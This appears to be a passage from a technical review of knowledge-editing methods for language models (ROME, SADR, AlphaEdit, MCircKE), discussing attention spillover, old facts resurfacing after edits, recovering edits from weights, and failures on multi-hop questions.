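$$\underset{\text{prefixes}}{\text{mean}}\;\Big[\sum_{(l,h)\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_{l,h}\,\big\|\,\alpha^{z}_{l,h}\big)\Big]$$

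Here $\alpha_{l,h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$ from the final position to each token in the unedited model, and $\alpha^{z}_{l,h}$ contains the same weights with the trial vector $z$ in place. The mean is over ROME's random prefixes. The set $S$ contains only the heads whose weight on "Needle" now exceeds the largest weight any head in that layer had on it before the edit.

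Suppose the highest weight any head in a layer originally gave "Needle" was 0.6. Another head can rise from 0.1 to 0.5 without penalty, but if it reaches 0.7, the penalty applies to its whole shift from 0.1. Restricting only the heads that exceed the original maximum gave a better balance between edit success and spillover than restricting all heads.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that models edited with ROME pass, with and without SADR. To pass an efficacy or paraphrase prompt, the model must give the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

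| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other relations | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
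| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 17.0 | 17.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 99.9 | 98.8 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.1 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 130.9% and 295.8% on the two kinds of prompt, with a loss of only 0.19% in edit success. These relative figures appear to come from GPT-NeoX, where pass rates rose from 15.1% to 34.9% and from 8.8% to 35.0%. In GPT-J, SADR recovered about 60% of what ROME had lost on distraction prompts but only 23% of what it had lost on other relations. Much of the loss on other relations probably comes from the new content at the subject, which SADR leaves in place. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

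The 0.19% also understates how much SADR weakens the edit, because it comes from comparing two words on the editing prompt. On paraphrases, the new answer's average probability fell from 76.9% with ROME to 53.7% with SADR in GPT-J, and from 64.1% to 47.0% in Llama 3 8B. On the editing prompt, the probability hardly changed in either model. Extra attention to "Needle" may therefore help an edit work with new wordings, even if it isn't needed for the original wording.

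In these runs, SADR's search took 80 steps and plain ROME's took 20. The extra steps alone don't seem to explain the improvement. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps, the learning rate and the essence-drift penalty in plain ROME on GPT-J, no setting gave as good a balance as SADR.

### Does an edit need the extra attention?

SADR's results seem to conflict with the claim by Holmov and colleagues that edits succeed through overattention. They argue that overattention is necessary because far fewer ROME edits succeeded when they kept their shared mask active during editing. If so, restraining it should prevent most edits, but with SADR the new answer still beats the old one in more than 99% of cases.

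However, Wang and colleagues measure attention weights, while Holmov and colleagues measure how much attention outputs contribute to the answer's score, which can rise even if the weights stay the same. An edit at "Needle" can hardly succeed unless that contribution rises, since attention has to carry the new answer to "of". The rise is therefore almost bound to be necessary in Holmov and colleagues' sense, but this leaves open whether the attention weights also have to increase.

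SADR can't settle this either, because it permits any drift below its threshold. A small experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL but blocked the gradient through the attention weights. The search for a value vector was then guided only by the vector's effect on what the heads copy, not by its effect on the attention weights.

About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. Among the rest, the new answer beat the old one in 71.4% of cases, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME. The pass rate on distraction prompts rose in both groups, from 16.0% to 40.3% in the easier half and from 9.0% to 37.7% in the harder half. Facts that were harder to edit under this restriction also tended to drift more under ordinary ROME, with a correlation of 0.748.

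These results suggest that many edits don't need a deliberate increase in attention, but others do. Even if the gradient is blocked during the search, the attention weights may shift when the edited model runs, because the new vector at "Needle" still enters the QK path.

A more decisive test would restore the old attention weights in every head above the edited layer, on the prompt where "Paris" is the intended answer. Wang and colleagues restored them in ten layers at a time, on prompts where the new object was wrong. In the same run, the experimenter could also record the contributions that Holmov and colleagues measured, to see how much of the attention spike they found remains when the weights can't change.

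If the edit failed, this would show that the vector ROME found depends on extra attention, but another vector might not. Testing that would require holding the attention weights fixed during the search as well as afterwards, and seeing how often the search finds a vector that works.

### When the old answer returns

The opposite failure occurs when the edited model gives the new answer, "Paris", to the plain question but the old answer, "Seattle", once certain text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They test it with added texts that all bring up the old answer in some way, and report how often the model outputs the old answer and how often it gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

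Across three kinds of added text, Llama 3 8B Instruct returned to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases after ROME edits and in 35% to 73% after AlphaEdit, although both methods had 100% efficacy on the plain prompts. The corrected version of ROME did no better than the original, at 40% to 64%, so the flaw in the released code isn't the cause.

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (which trains a separate network to predict the weight changes), so these figures don't show how often edits revert in general. They show that the old answer can return with every method tested, and that high efficacy doesn't rule this out.

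To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and on the same prompt with the added text. They then copied vectors from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying the vector at the last subject token mattered most in earlier layers, where it lowered the new answer's probability. Copying the vector at the final position mattered most in later layers, where the old answer overtook the new one. Some effect at the final position is inevitable, since the model computes its prediction from there, but the result still shows that the old answer takes the lead late in the network.

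### A weaker edit at the subject

Unusual text added before "Needle" may weaken the edit by moving the key there away from the average that ROME used. The edited layer would then return less of the new value. Xie and colleagues didn't measure keys, but their other results fit this explanation.

They used the logit lens to follow the new answer, "Paris", and the old answer, "Seattle", at the last subject token, "Needle". In layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the new answer was less probable with the added text than without it, but the old answer still ranked below it throughout the earlier layers. The added text therefore seems to suppress the new answer at this token without restoring the old one, although the logit lens is unreliable this early in a network and may miss some information about the old answer.

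### Late heads that promote the old answer

The old answer must therefore reach the final position from elsewhere. In the later layers, the outputs of some attention modules strongly favoured it, while it ranked lower in the outputs of feed-forward modules than in their inputs. When Xie and colleagues set the outputs of selected late attention layers to zero, the old answer no longer overtook the new one in the copying test.

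They then used the logit lens to find individual heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1, and zeroed those heads. The table shows the average probabilities of both answers after ROME edits, with the added text in the prompt.

| Model | Old answer, all heads | Old answer, heads removed | New answer, all heads | New answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
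| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

In all three models, the old answer is still well ahead of the new one after the heads are removed. In Llama, the old answer loses 21.6 percentage points but the new answer gains only 4.2, so most of the lost probability goes to other words. We would expect this if the subject's vector contains less of the new fact for the remaining heads to retrieve. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones. However, Xie and colleagues chose these heads because they promoted the old answer, so some drop in its probability was almost guaranteed.

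They also divided the heads into smaller parts. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix into separate directions, so that its output $z$ becomes a weighted sum:

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v_i^{\top} x$$

The vectors $u_i$ are directions in which the head can write. They depend only on the weights, while each coefficient $\lambda_i$ depends on the head's input $x$. For each head, Xie and colleagues picked the 5% of directions whose removal most lowered the old answer's probability under the logit lens. A head in Llama 3 8B has at most 128 directions, so 5% is about six.

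In head 20 of layer 27 in Llama, the weighted sum of these few directions had the old answer among its top five words in 64% of cases, and the new answer in under 5%. In a head in layer 23, the old answer was in the top five in only 6% of cases, so the pattern is much clearer in some heads than in others. Removing the chosen 5% of directions while the model ran lowered the old answer's average probability from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing 10% lowered it to 48.6%.

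The test does not establish Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these directions encode the original knowledge. The directions are the same for every prompt, so they can't by themselves link the Space Needle to Seattle. They may only be the directions a head uses to write city names, while the input determines which city. The prompt also contains the old answer, so a head that only copies words from the context would produce the same result.

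One could separate copying from recall by putting the same text about Seattle before a question about an invented landmark. If the same heads promoted "Seattle" just as strongly, they would be copying it from the prompt, but if they promoted it only for the Space Needle, some trace of the original fact would have to be involved. Without this control, the return of "Seattle" is weak evidence that the edited model still stores the old fact.

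### Recovering the old answer from the weights

A method that never mentions the old answer gives stronger evidence. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that a defender has an edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix or any information about the edited fact. They tried to identify the new answer (tracing) and restore the model's original behavior (reversing).

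The tracing method trains the other weights of the edited layer until the model, given the same five meaningless tokens each time, names the new object. Training used 600 examples, each with a different edited matrix. On new ROME edits, the trained model named the right object in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. On relations absent from the training data, accuracy was at least 87%. The new answer can therefore be recovered from the edited matrix without the subject's name. ROME's formula suggests that this works because the edit can only push the layer's output in one direction, which leads later layers to the new answer.

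Reversing uses singular value decomposition again, this time on the edited matrix:

$$\hat W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The terms run from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. Because an edit has to make one answer very prominent, Youssef and colleagues guessed that it would dominate the first few terms. They dropped the first $k$ terms and used the rest as the new matrix, with no training. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table shows the best results for 310 ROME edits across values of $k$ from 0 to 15.

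| Model | Terms dropped | Original output returns | New object remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the edit is easier than restoring the original output. After reversal, GPT-J produced neither the new object nor the original token for almost 18% of prompts. The original token also isn't always a fact. GPT-2 XL completed "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name, and" both before editing and after reversal. This counts as a success, although the model never named a country.

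### What recovery proves about storage

When "Seattle" returns, it must come from weights still in the model, as with the mask's reversal of unseen edits. Unlike the mask, this method needs no training on earlier edits. Its success shows that ROME does not erase every trace of a fact.

The result is less surprising in GPT-2 XL, where the first term of the decomposition points in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Dropping that term alone restored the original output in 87.1% of cases. ROME adds a matrix to the original one, so subtracting nearly the same matrix should restore nearly the original behaviour. This follows from the form of the update and would be true wherever the fact had been stored.

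In Llama 3 8B, the similarity for the first term was only about 0.2, and dropping that term restored just 5.5% of outputs. The edit is spread over several terms and mixed with some of the original weights. Recovery in this model took more terms and was less complete, but that doesn't prove the edit destroyed the fact, because the method may have left part of the update in place or removed original weights needed for the answer.

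Recovering the old fact also can't show which layer held it. After the top terms are gone, "Seattle" may come from the rest of the edited matrix or from the unedited layers. One test would be to replace the edited layer's whole output at "Needle" with its average over many texts. If "Seattle" still returned, the other layers would be enough to produce it.

Recovery also doesn't show that the edited model was still computing "Seattle" at "Needle" while it answered "Paris". Weights that can produce an answer after an intervention may contribute little to that answer in an ordinary run. To show that the old fact is suppressed, meaning that the model retrieves it and then overrides it, one would need to find "Seattle" in the edited model's activations on a prompt that doesn't mention Seattle.

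## Why edits seldom carry over to facts that depend on them

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, the people around it would speak French, and visitors would pay in euros. ROME's loss covers none of these consequences. It is lower when the model predicts "Paris" on prompts about the tower's city, so the model will answer "France" or "euros" to related questions only if later layers derive those answers from the new vector at "Needle".

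If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, asking for the local language is a good test of whether the change carries over, because the right answer, French, isn't the word the edit promotes. Asking "What is the capital of the country where the Space Needle stands?" is a weaker test. The correct answer changes from Washington, D.C. to Paris, but a model that outputs "Paris" whenever the tower is mentioned would also pass, without inferring the capital from the new location.

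### Ripple effects and multi-hop questions

The ripple effects of an edit are the other facts that a model must add, change or drop to stay consistent with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced the term and a benchmark, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They score only edits that succeeded, and only on test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table gives ROME's accuracy in GPT-2 XL on four of their six criteria, with examples about the Space Needle.

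| Criterion | Example after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The Space Needle is in France | 26.5% |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new object | The river through the Space Needle's city is the Seine | 37.9% |
| Combining the edit with a fact that leads to the subject | The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in Paris | 37.7% |
| Other relations stay the same | The architect hasn't changed | 37.6% |

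Edits carried over least often to dependent facts when the subject was well known. ROME in GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen entities and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts about popular entities depend on the edited one. Accuracy was always at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject. This is surprising because a different name should produce a different key, but many alternative names may share most of their tokens with the original.

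A multi-hop question asks for the end of a chain of facts, in which each answer is the subject of the next fact. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built such questions from chains of two to four facts and edited one or more facts in each chain. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately, and counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered any of three phrasings of the question. Unedited GPT-J got 40.5% of the chains right. After editing with ROME, it got 7.4% right, although it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts when asked directly. Editing greatly reduced accuracy, but the unedited model already failed on more than half the chains, even though it could recall every fact in them.

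Later models and methods show the same gap. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on MQuAKE's invented facts. After ROME edits, the model answered 86.8% of the single-fact questions correctly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 27.0% to 17.6%. With AlphaEdit, multi-hop accuracy fell to 10.1%.

Ripple scores are hard to compare between methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran RippleEdits with 100 edits on newer models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Only edits that passed an initial check counted toward the score, and the number that passed ranged from 18 to 99. A method could therefore score well on dependent facts because only its easiest edits had passed.

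### When the model works out the intermediate entity

Answering a two-step question requires an intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, that doesn't appear in the text. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) looked for the layer where the bridge entity first appears in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They inserted vectors from the question into a second prompt that asked the model to describe an entity, then checked whether it described the bridge entity.

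When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at "Imagine" in layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer, Yoko Ono, became readable at the last token in layer 13.5. When it answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues infer that the second lookup sometimes starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the necessary knowledge.

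To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue, giving it a second pass through the lower layers. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so these figures are an upper limit on what one fixed pair could achieve.

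Exactly what information reaches the last token is less clear. In three of the six models, the final answer became readable there at a lower average layer than the bridge entity. The averages cover different subsets of questions, but attention may often deliver attributes of Lennon, such as his wife's name, before anything that identifies Lennon himself.

For editing, it matters which step of the question uses the edited fact. Take "The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in the city of", where the edited fact comes second. The name "Space Needle" never appears. In GPT-J, ROME usually edits layer 5, and the new value comes out only if that layer receives something close to the Space Needle's key. If the model works out which tower is meant in layer 9, it is past the edited matrix, and any layers above that can supply "Seattle" still have their old weights. (The fair was itself in Seattle,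 so a model could also answer without identifying the tower. Biran and colleagues filtered out questions with shortcuts of this kind.)

Completing "The river through the city with the Space Needle is" takes two steps: recalling the edited fact that the Space Needle is in Paris, then recalling the river that runs through Paris. The prompt names the Space Needle, so the edit takes effect at "Needle" as usual. The remaining layers then have to retrieve the river from the new vector as they would from a representation of Paris, but ROME never trained the vector for this use.

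*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) supports the first half of this account. It found that models tend to retrieve facts about a subject the question doesn't name from deeper feed-forward layers than they use to recall single facts, and it proposed IFMET, which edits both shallow and deep layers. In a reimplementation by Yao, Fang and colleagues, IFMET scored 23.2% on the multi-hop questions, compared with 17.6% for ROME, and 46.1% on a set of real-world changes, compared with 8.4% for ROME.

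Editing only late layers doesn't solve the problem either. In one example from the same work, after an edit with WISE, a method that changes a late layer, the new answer appeared abruptly at layer 29 of 32. That is early enough for the model to output the fact, but leaves very few layers for another reasoning step that uses it.

### Is the knowledge missing from late layers?

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, offer a somewhat different explanation of why unedited models fail. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared the scores of the right answer (here, Leopold) and two wrong ones. The right answer scored highest in 52.3% of cases, and the bridge entity (here, Mozart's mother Maria) in 42.4%.

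Since the vector at "mother" can't depend on the text after it, it already favours "Maria" in its upper layers. In failed cases, attention read this vector at around layer 28. The last few layers then raised the score of "Leopold", so they contained some of the knowledge for the second step, but they raised the score of "Maria" more. The second step was therefore too weak to change the answer, whereas the strictest version of the timing account predicts that it would be absent.

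Yu and colleagues added a component that lets layer 6 read vectors from higher layers before the model runs again. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%. They trained the component, so part of the gain may come from training on the task.

Yao, Fang and colleagues found both kinds of failure in unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct. For some questions, they could detect the bridge entity at the last token in only 17.7% of cases, and copying it there from the earlier position often corrected the answer. For others, it was present in 59.8% of cases but apparently too weak to trigger the next lookup, and strengthening it worked better. An edited fact has to avoid both failures to carry over to the facts that depend on it.

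### ROME at different steps and layers

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, examined whether the best layer to edit depends on which step of a question uses the edited fact. They edited GPT-J with ROME and tested it on 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. "Direct" is accuracy on a reworded question about the edited fact alone.

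| Edited layers | Edited fact first: direct | Two-step | Edited fact second: direct | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

As the timing account predicts, an edit works best in an early layer when the edited fact is needed first, and in a late layer when it is needed second. Late edits barely work even on direct questions, so the raw figures make the second trend look weaker than it is. As a share of direct accuracy, two-step accuracy for facts needed second rises from about 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. No single layer suits both cases, which is the first of three failure types that He and colleagues describe.

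The second is the loss of generalisation at higher layers, visible in the "direct" columns. He and colleagues attribute it to drift in the subject's key. They found that the cosine similarity between the key in the editing prompt and the key in a reworded prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. By layer 20 the vector at "Needle" contains more information from the preceding text, so "Which city has the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle" give less similar keys, and the edited layer returns less of the new value.

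Drift and accuracy are correlated, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other. ROME's update also gives less weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so cosine similarity doesn't control its response. Fewer attention heads remain above late edits to read the subject, which is another reason for these edits to generalise badly. Supplying layer 20 with the original key while the model reads the reworded question would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to drift.

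The third failure is overfitting to the edited fact. When the first step of a question used the edited fact, the model often gave that fact's answer instead of taking the second step. Similarly, the edited GPT-2 Medium answered "China" when asked for the currency of Thierry Mugler's home country. To measure this, He and colleagues removed the first-step answer from the model's output and counted how many more questions it then got right. These additional questions made up 3.2% of the correct answers in the unedited model, 29.8% after an edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after an edit in six layers. Yu and colleagues saw the same error without any editing, so ROME seems to worsen an existing weakness.

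As a remedy, He and colleagues propose Redundant Editing, which puts the same fact into several layers at once. With six layers, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from questions where the edited fact was second, on which accuracy reached 39.8%. Accuracy on the others fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. When the edited fact is second, the right answer is the edited object itself, so a model that gives that object too readily will also score well. The six-layer edit did make GPT-J more likely to give the edited object for other subjects. Its neighbourhood score on 100 CounterFact records was 17.0, compared with 76.3 for layer 5 alone, and its text became far more repetitive. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 39.8% comes from the model combining the two facts correctly and how much from it giving the edited object too readily.

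### Editing the routing as well as the fact

Changing a value in a feed-forward layer does not change the attention weights. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, argue that a multi-hop edit has to change those too. They first searched GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, for attention heads that serve the bridge entity and heads that serve the final answer. They ran prompts with the wrong subject, replaced one head's output with its output from a run with the right subject, and measured how much of the correct preference returned.

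Of 54 heads with an effect of at least 1%, 14 mainly restored the bridge entity, 9 mainly restored the final answer, and 31 did both. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second. This order fits the timing account, though most heads are in neither group. Zhao and colleagues measured the bridge effect on prompts that ask for the bridge entity directly, so their test doesn't show that the same heads compute it inside a two-step question.

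Their editing method, MCircKE, scores every connection $e$ between components with

$$\text{score}(e) = \Delta_e \cdot \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\; g_e(t), \qquad t = 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the difference between the connection's activations with the right and the wrong subject. The gradient $g_e(t)$ measures how strongly the loss responds to that activation when the input is a fraction $t$ of the way from the wrong subject to the right one. MCircKE keeps the highest-scoring connections, 4,000 in GPT-2 Large, and freezes every matrix outside this circuit. Each matrix $W$ inside the circuit becomes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices, $r = 32$ limits the rank of the change and $\alpha$ scales it. The change can therefore reach the QK and OV paths of attention heads, unlike a ROME edit.

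The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions, with single-fact accuracy in brackets. CaKE, a method from Yao, Fang and colleagues, trains the model on invented tasks that require the new fact as an intermediate step.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% (53.0%) | 35.0% (71.7%) | 50.4% (64.9%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% (61.5%) | 40.5% (76.7%) | 49.0% (73.9%) |
| GPT-J | 23.2% (52.5%) | 56.3% (85.3%) | 59.3% (85.2%) |
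| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0% (85.8%) | 35.4% (84.5%) | 46.2% (87.9%) |

MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrinks from 15 points in GPT-2 Large to 3 in GPT-J, and ROME does much better in Qwen than in the older models. The two smaller models also recall the edited fact itself less often after an MCircKE edit than after a CaKE edit.

To find the circuit, MCircKE chains the benchmark's original facts into a multi-hop prompt, so unlike ROME, it has information about which consequence will be tested. Someone editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris would have to choose in advance between the local language, river and currency, or search for a circuit for each. Every search requires gradients for all connections, and Zhao and colleagues have tested only one edit at a time. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most 0.24 points, but these benchmarks contain no questions about neighbouring landmarks,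 where spillover would appear first.

Zhao and colleagues support their argument about routing with an ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large. Training only the feed-forward layers gave 26.0% on multi-hop questions, training everything gave 39.3%, and training only the circuit gave 67.7%. Updating attention seems to help, but restricting training to the circuit made a bigger difference. The ablation did not include training only the feed-forward layers inside the circuit, which would have isolated attention's share of the improvement.

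### Suppressed old fact or unusable new one?

Perhaps edits seldom carry over to dependent facts because they only suppress the old fact, which returns when a question retrieves it by a route the edit didn't change. Alternatively, the edit may store the new fact in a form that makes the model output "Paris" but that later steps can't use as a representation of the city.

Most failures after ROME edits don't contain the old answer. Cohen and colleagues labelled 200 failures in each of three models, and the old answer appeared in 27% of them in GPT-2 XL, 24% in GPT-NeoX and 20.5% in LLaMA 7B. The rest were evasions, such as "unknown", or wrong and irrelevant text. The shares may be higher for questions whose answer should change, since RippleEdits also includes questions where the old answer is correct and can't count as a failure. Even so, these results suggest that the old fact resurfacing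 is not the main reason edits fail to carry over.

A model can draw consequences from a new fact even if the old one survives in its weights. Stating the new fact in the prompt changes no weights and so leaves the old fact intact, yet it beat ROME on RippleEdits by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 in LLaMA 7B. Prompting probably works better because it gives "Paris" its own position in the text, which a ROME edit does not. The early layers can then add information about France and the Seine at that position, as they would in any other sentence.

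Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, should help for the same reason. Once the model has written "Paris", it starts the next step from the lowest layer again. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this prompting raised GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy after ROME from 7.4% to 19.9%. The unedited model reached 39.5% with the same prompting. Editing therefore still lowered accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 33 without the prompting, even though timing should no longer matter. Spillover from the edited subject, which is still in the context, could account for some of the remaining drop.

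He and colleagues lean towards suppression, partly because the original answer stayed among the model's top ten words in 46% of cases after an edit. But "Seattle" could rank that high just because it is a well-known American city.

The better explanation probably depends on where the edited fact falls in the chain. If it comes second, the edited layer never receives the right key, so the edit leaves the old fact intact on that route. The gains from editing deeper layers support this explanation. If the edited fact comes first, the new vector is in place, and the problem is how well later layers can use it. If so, the old answer should return mostly when the edited fact comes second, but the published error counts don't separate the two cases.

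Patching could reveal more about questions where the edited fact comes first. An experimenter could run the model on "The river through the city with the Louvre is", take the vector at "Louvre" just above the edited layer, and use it to replace the edited vector at "Needle". If the model then answered "Seine", the later steps would be working and the problem would be in the vector that ROME wrote.
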